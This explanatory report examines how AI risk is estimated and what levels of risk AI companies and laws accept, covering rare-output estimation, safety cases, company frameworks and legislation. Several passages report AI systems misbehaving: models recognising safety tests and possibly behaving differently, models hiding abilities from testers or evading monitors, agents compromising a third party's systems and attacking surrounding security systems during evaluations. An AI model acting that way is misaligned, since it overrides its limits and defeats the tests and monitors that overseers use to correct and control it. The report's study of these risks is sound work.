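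A related line of work, low-probability estimation, tries to estimate how often a model would give a certain output across a precisely defined set of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods on small models. One searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having oversampled them. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates from it to the rare output. Both gave more accurate estimates than random sampling, and the search method did better than the other.

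*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It finds that one estimation method can be biased because it splits the model's internal values into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. The method makes the parts uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other.

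Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction to a model's answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect answers from it, and reduce the weight of each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the original is 10% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 500 answers from the original would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

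The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but that saving offsets the extra testing needed for only about one more nine of reliability. It also misses any harmful answer that the unsafe version is very unlikely to give. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a question could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate figure for one question is a poor guide to the risk for another. One model answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but after 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them at least once.

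Outsiders usually can't alter a company's model in this way. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The researchers generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, search for similar prompts with even worse results, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, a random prompt has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, chance of producing the final behaviour. With as few as 200 prompts, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave extremely long answers.

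Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures don't estimate how often this happens in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution. Such figures can still show which of two models is worse under the same conditions.

All these methods need an output that a computer can recognise. A harmful answer is only one step towards a catastrophe, since an attacker still has to obtain materials and avoid the police. A developer has to combine the estimate with guesses about those steps, and the guesses may be much less certain.

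### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the trials it passes are not evidence of how it will behave in real use.

If the model recognises a fraction *f* of the trials, only (1 − *f*) × *n* of them count, and the rule of three becomes

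*p* ≈ 3/((1 − *f*) · *n*)

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, the developer can support a claim that the risk is below 1%, not below 0.1%. If the model recognises every trial, no number of trials is enough. Both conclusions assume the worst case, in which the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. A model may recognise a test and behave the same, but a developer that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for it.

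Extrapolation doesn't solve the problem. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same population, which is false if the model can tell them apart. An estimate made by altering the model's internal activity may be harder for the model to distort, but it still starts from the researchers' questions.

One remedy is to make tests resemble real use. Eshra and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that estimates how often bad behaviour occurs in conversations like those in deployment, but its estimates become less precise when the behaviour is rare enough. As of 2026, realistic tests are therefore weakest for rare events, and some of the methods built for those events use prompts that no customer would write.

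### Safety cases

A developer can combine this evidence in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then challenge any step, which they can't do when a developer publishes only a score.

Suppose a safety case claims that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, and that monitors would stop it if it were. If the first claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the second a 5% chance, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1%, provided that the errors are independent. But a model that hid its abilities from the testers might also deceive the monitors. The chance that both claims are wrong could then be as high as 2%.

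In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise the newer worry that a company in a hurry can have an AI model write a safety case that reads well but that nobody understands. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues would require the person who decides on a release to show that they can explain the argument, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. That person would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

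They tried the method on a fictional robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They found that they could apply it to both, and that doing so led them to improve the safety case as they went. But they didn't give the proposed tests to any decision-makers, so nobody yet knows whether they can distinguish an executive who understands the system from one who has memorised the answers.

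No one has measured how often safety cases are wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that engineers weren't recording how often properties they claimed to have proved turned out to be false. Until someone collects such records for AI, a safety case is better at exposing weak reasoning than at supporting a particular risk estimate.

### When no trial is possible

Before the first release of a superintelligence there are no real trials, so the rule of three gives no upper limit on the risk. Developers can test the system in confinement, as in Bostrom's model of launch tests, but those tests show only how it behaves while confined. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) makes the general point that laboratory results are unlikely to give certainty about behaviour elsewhere.

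A company might point to its record instead. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for development methods in which, after *n* successes and with no other evidence, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a company has released ten models without a catastrophe, its next release therefore has an 11 in 12 chance of going well. It would need about 1,000 safe releases to bring the remaining risk down to 0.1%. This estimate is generous, because the formula assumes that the next model is like the earlier ones, and people worry about superintelligence because it would be different.

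Some philosophers conclude that such a risk has no sharp probability. They draw on a distinction that goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes, between *risk*, where people know the odds, and *uncertainty*, where they don't. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) applies this distinction to a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity can survive in four ways: AI may never become extremely powerful, people may ban it, it may have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people may detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

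Grossi shows how easily that figure changes. If half of the ways to detect dangerous systems depended on well-behaved AI, they would be useless if AI had turned out badly. The last safeguard would then fail 75% of the time, and the chance of doom would rise to 9.4%. If a third of those ways depended on well-behaved AI and another third on a successful ban, it would be 10.4%. There may also be other ways to survive that nobody has thought of. If these had a 50% chance of failing all together, the original figure would halve to 3.1%. If they were four separate ways, each with a 50% chance of failing, it would drop to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that the probability of doom probably has no definite value or range without assumptions about these unknown possibilities.

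*Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025) also warns that the four-part model may overstate the danger by leaving out ways to survive, such as a world with many competing superhuman systems. But unknown ways to fail would raise the estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to be a basis for estimating its probability.

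Grossi's calculations are a good argument against treating 6.25% as a finding, but a weaker one against using probabilities at all, because a developer still has to release the system or hold it back. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the developer to the engineers who warned against launching Challenger. They had no large set of trials either, and anyone making such a choice must rely on rough estimates from experts. A developer that refuses to name a probability but releases the system anyway is acting as if the risk were low enough.

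### What a threshold can still do

A decision based on a threshold doesn't require a precise estimate if all reasonable estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. Grossi's variations run from 0.39% to 10.4%, a 27-fold range, and all are above a threshold of 0.1%. With a threshold of 1%, some would be above it and others below.

When the estimates disagree, the regulator needs a rule for which side the uncertainty counts against. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains two measures that could help, using a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and three are hidden. *Belief* in a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. *Plausibility* is 4/6, because the three hidden sides might have stars too. The gap is due to ignorance, and it narrows as people see more sides.

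Suppose the evidence about an AI system gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.5% and a plausibility of 20%. With a threshold of 1%, the system passes if the regulator uses belief and fails if it uses plausibility. Using plausibility puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can meet the threshold only by finding evidence that rules out danger. That is appropriate when the possible harm is extinction, because waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting too long, but it would be excessive when the possible harm is a faulty recipe.

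People can apply a threshold to the parts of the risk they can measure, such as the chance that thieves steal the model, even if they don't know the total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that researchers can still find out which assumptions matter most and which safety measures work under many different assumptions. If the estimate is 0.39% under one assumption and 10.4% under another, the developer knows to study those assumptions next.

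### Signs of a bad demonstration

A very small, precise number from a single risk model should make a regulator suspicious. If a company reports a risk of 3.2 in a billion, the regulator can ask how likely the model is to be wrong and what the risk would be in that case. Unless the product of those two numbers is also near a billionth, the company's figure covers only a small part of the risk. A company that hasn't considered whether its model could be wrong probably hasn't looked very hard for mistakes.

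Tests that don't resemble real use are harder to spot from a report, because 300,000 trials without a failure look impressive even if the trials were unrealistic. An auditor can mix a sample of the tests with a sample of real requests and see whether people, or the model itself, can tell them apart. If they can, the auditor should give the trials less weight. The auditor should also check whether the tests gave the model any opportunity to do harm.

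It is also a bad sign if the developer chose its threshold after seeing the result. A developer that set its threshold in advance can still cheat by repeating a test until the system passes. If the true risk is 0.1% per trial, a batch of 3,000 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so a developer that runs 20 batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one such batch to publish. To prevent this, the developer can give a regulator the threshold, the number of trials and the definition of failure before testing starts, and report every batch afterward.

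## Judging the risk that AI companies and laws accept

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that describes how the company will handle catastrophic risks from its models. None of the frameworks gives a probability of catastrophe at which the company would hold a model back, so they don't commit the companies to such a threshold before testing starts.

### What the three companies promise

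Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain in regular reports whether it believes the risks from its models are "justified by corresponding benefits". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" before the company releases a dangerous model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards to bring the remaining risk "to an acceptable level".

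Anthropic's phrase describes a cost-benefit test, so it sets no ceiling on the risk. OpenAI has to decide how much minimising is sufficient, although its phrase sounds stricter. Google DeepMind lists things to consider, such as how well the safeguards work and how widely it will release the model, but doesn't state what level of risk it accepts. It wants safeguards in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

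| Company | Absolute or added risk | What happens when a model passes a danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reports absolute risk, but may justify going ahead by pointing to the risk from rivals | Maintains or strengthens safeguards. For its most capable models, promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have contained the risk and it has not |
| OpenAI | Absolute, but may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones | At the "High" level, adds safeguards before release. At "Critical", halts development until it has specified safeguards for that stage too |
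| Google DeepMind | Both. For misuse, it considers what other public models can already do | Adds safeguards and reviews the remaining risk before outside release |

OpenAI and Anthropic use numbers in their frameworks to define severe harm and automated research, but neither company sets a limit on how likely harm may be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic considers its research automated if models could replace all its researchers at no more than five times the cost.

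### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. In exchange, it promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Outsiders must review the report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

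OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before them. But the framework no longer specifies what level of remaining risk is too high, and requires only that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce it.

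Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. The latest, from April 2026, adds a lower set of capability levels for dangers that are significant but not severe. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this version an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

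Companies have also adjusted their standards shortly before having to meet them. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that one of its security standards didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee determined to steal a model. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from theft. That may well be right, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic was correcting the standard or making it easier to meet.

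### The first model at OpenAI's highest level

Two events in the summer of 2026 tested OpenAI's framework. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks compromised a third party's systems, in what it calls the Hugging Face incident. The company then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks. In August, it found early signs that Astra, a different model, might have reached the framework's Critical level for cyberattacks.

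OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The same post said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

As precautions, the company had held back its largest training run until 28 August and added new monitoring, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. In another test, researchers gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model attempted such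 an attack in 56% of trials, and Astra in none.

These are large improvements, but they don't show how much risk remained. If Astra had passed 300 such tests, the rule of three would support only the conclusion that it misbehaves less than 1% of the time under those conditions. And if each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals, though other safeguards might still catch him. Monitoring, one of those safeguards, had also become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to.

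OpenAI had also planned to update its framework before any model became Critical. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it. Two weeks later, OpenAI described the safeguards it required for release in the same post in which it judged Astra's good enough. The Critical level did lead the company to slow down and spend more on safety. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back at a refusal rate of 80%, because it never said what rate would be too low.

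### Why companies measure abilities instead of risk

In conventional risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, a product's maker first specifies its intended use, operating conditions and likely users, and can then estimate how likely each harm is. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use, and what it can do depends on the user's instructions, its tools and the software around it. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

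Before release, a company can measure a model's abilities much more easily than it can estimate the chance that someone will use them to cause harm. It therefore asks whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, instead of how likely it is that some novice will. This is a reasonable way to decide when a model needs safeguards, but it doesn't help decide how much risk to accept once they are in place.

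Two models can also pass the same test and carry very different risks. If one model is available to 1,000 vetted laboratories and an equally capable one to a billion people, many more of the second model's users will want to hurt someone. Koessler and colleagues propose deriving the capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk, but the companies haven't published any such level.

Even abilities are becoming harder to measure. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. In July it clarified that if AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down by as much, it won't count that as the dramatic acceleration it is watching for, because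 the overall trend may simply continue. But a model that sped up research that much would already be doing much of it, including research that people use to judge whether later models are safe.

### What the laws leave to the developer

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each major risk, a developer that signs normally has to define measurable tiers of danger based on what models can do. It must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. The developer sets the tiers and acceptance criteria itself, but has to justify both.

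California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use, and they must follow it. The law sets no maximum probability for such a risk, so a developer that publishes a lax threshold and keeps to it has complied. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking their own thresholds, which gives them some reason to publish lax ones.

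The laws have still changed what companies examine. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with both texts. It covers harms that kill as few as 51 people, while the company's own framework starts at thousands of deaths. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as attempts to sway elections. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm, but the European code led the company to cover the subject again.

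OpenAI also promises to write down why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might make that justification fail. This is useful because people can later check whether those conditions have arisen. But the company gives no figure for its "acceptable levels" of risk.

Members of the US Congress want to give the government more say in how much AI risk to accept. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

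- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to other people.

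Liability would make a company count more of the harm it might do to others, so it would reduce the risk further. This works for damage that a company can pay for, but it adds little protection against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Requiring approval before release deals with extinction more directly, but the regulator then needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which the companies have avoided stating. Without one, officials will judge what is acceptable case by case, under pressure from companies with a finished product to sell.

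### The dispute over added risk

*Added risk*, called marginal risk in company frameworks, is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose a free model already gives anyone correct instructions for a cyberattack. If another developer makes its own model refuse such requests, attackers will use the free one, so the refusals will annoy honest customers without preventing any attacks. A developer that can't change what its rivals do has good reason to spend its safety budget on something else.

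This reasoning causes trouble when everyone uses it. Suppose two companies build superintelligence by the same method, and there is a 10% chance that the method is flawed, in which case either system would kill everyone. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds no risk if the other goes ahead. If both release, humanity faces a 10% risk that neither company considers its own, and that would not exist if both had held back.

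The baseline can also creep upwards if a rule limits the risk each release adds but not the total. Suppose a regulator lets each release add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe. If five companies each release two models a year and use the full allowance, they add one point every year. After three years the yearly risk is three points higher, although every release was within the limit.

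Dividing the risk among companies does not make it small either, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If five of them share a 10% risk equally, each is responsible for 2 percentage points, which is 20 times a threshold of 0.1%.

All three companies limit how they use the argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also disclose this publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. These conditions stop a company from lowering its safeguards all the way to the rival's level, but if several companies adopted them, all could end up with safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful developer.

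Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it judges safeguards against misuse, but does not list them when it judges safeguards against a model that acts on goals of its own. This distinction is sensible because a terrorist who already has one helpful model gains little from a second, while each new model that might escape control adds to the risk. Anthropic does not make this distinction, but if an argument about rivals' models plays a major part in a decision, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the risk report. The company must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

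Critics worry that judging by added risk lets companies treat their rivals' behaviour as fixed when they could negotiate to change it. Anthropic's last requirement partly answers this objection. A company that has to report its efforts every few months can't entirely ignore the possibility of negotiating, though it could meet the requirement with a few speeches.

### The companies' defence and their staff's estimates

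Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, a hundred times the level that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for a member of the public. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, which includes more than extinction.

These estimates cover AI from every company, so they don't show that Anthropic accepts a 10% risk from its own models. But applying the written standards to a risk of that size shows how little they exclude. Few people would say that safeguards had "sufficiently" minimised a 10% chance of extinction, but Anthropic could still justify such a risk under its policy if the benefits were large enough, or by claiming that rivals would impose it anyway.

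In its defence, Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The defence depends on numbers the company doesn't give. Suppose the risk from everyone else would be 10% if Anthropic didn't exist, and its own models add one percentage point. To leave the world safer, its research and example have to cut the others' risk by more than a tenth, to below 9%. If competition from Anthropic also makes its rivals hurry and raises their risk to 11%, the cut has to be more than 18%. Either cut is possible, since a single good safety technique could spread to every developer. But a company that says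 it lowers the total risk should at least estimate how much risk it adds and how much it removes.

The defence is also weaker for a leading company, which could slow down without letting a careless rival overtake it. Anthropic accepts this and promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will rarely have such evidence when several companies are close together.

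### MIRI's criticism of missing numbers

In 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined the safety frameworks of five AI companies in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay MIRI published as their personal views. They found that none of the companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or planned to estimate that risk. Several of those frameworks have since been replaced, but the criticism still applies to the current ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

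Their main argument is that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and then treat the list as complete. A company should also ask how likely it is to overlook a dangerous ability, to miss it in testing, or to lack a good enough safeguard against it. Suppose each of these failures has a 5% chance, given that the earlier steps went well. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If one in 20 such failures led to catastrophe, the total risk would be about 0.7%, seven times a threshold of 0.1%, even though the company was 95% sure of every step.

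In its policy at the time, for example, Anthropic promised to make a convincing case that it had left out no important threat, but it left out highly persuasive AI on the grounds that nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that ignorance is no reason to assume a danger is small. An argument that the risk from persuasion was below some stated percentage would have been a good reason to leave it out.

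Collman and colleagues want companies to publish these numbers, even though they would be guesses, so that critics can find the mistakes. They point out that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the risk levels at which it would stop. They also suspect that AI companies avoid honest estimates because the results would alarm investors and politicians.

The title's charge of unreasonable confidence is harder to support. A company that gives no number may be very unsure, and Anthropic now promises to say so when it considers the risks significant. But the case for publishing an estimate doesn't depend on the company's motives. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its new reports would quantify risk, but its policy requires only an "overall risk assessment", which the company could write without figures.

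### Limits that move only with better safeguards

If the main obstacle to caution is that rivals won't stop, companies could agree to stop together. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, developers could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

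Such an agreement would remove the excuse that a rival is about to release something worse. It could also trigger a promise Anthropic has made. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained catastrophic risk, it must match their precautions or delay its most capable models until it can.

The companies would need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual words in a passage of *N* words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its perplexity is

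e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)/*N*)

A lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to 1/5 lowers the perplexity to 5. A limit might therefore forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate.

Four days later the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's own scores and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer could, for example, shift some of the probability in each prediction to random words. If this halved the probability of every correct word, perplexity would double, although the model's first choice of word would usually stay the same.

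Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its prediction of text. That side effect would be unfortunate, since OpenAI had to pause this kind of training in the summer. A broad set of tests would be harder to evade, but developers would have to keep replacing tests that models had mastered.

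With a better measure, the companies would still have to agree on what "adequate safeguards" means. The proposal limits AI systems' abilities, not their risk, so it has the same gap as the existing frameworks. Its advantage is that several companies would have to accept the same definition, and each would have a motive to check the others' claims.

### A checklist for one framework

A reader can judge any of these documents by checking whether it includes what a threshold must have to work. The table shows these checks for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the only one of the three whose highest level a model is known to have reached.

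| Question | What the framework provides | Enough to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes |
| Risk per what? | A review of each major release, but no risk per year or per use | No |
| What number or test? | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No |
| What evidence? | One report on the model's abilities and one on its safeguards and remaining risk | Partly |
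| How many exposures? | A separate judgement for each release, with no limit on their total risk | No |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee | Not independent |

OpenAI could fill most of the gaps with a one-sentence promise, such as to keep the chance that all its models together cause harm on this scale below 1 in 10,000 a year (an invented number). The limit would have to cover all the models together because the risks from separate releases add up, even if OpenAI's advisers find each one acceptable. OpenAI might be unable to show that it had met the limit, but the public would then at least learn that the company couldn't support a claim that strong.

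The rating for evidence is only "partly" because the framework sets no standard for how strong the evidence must be. The advisory group could accept 300 clean trials or demand 300,000, and the larger number would support an upper bound on the failure rate a thousand times lower.

OpenAI has made the most progress on independence since it wrote the framework. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and on publication. If the assessors can publish unwelcome findings, OpenAI will find it much harder to overstate its evidence. Under the framework, though, company leaders, who have the most to gain from releasing a model, can still reject advice to hold it back.
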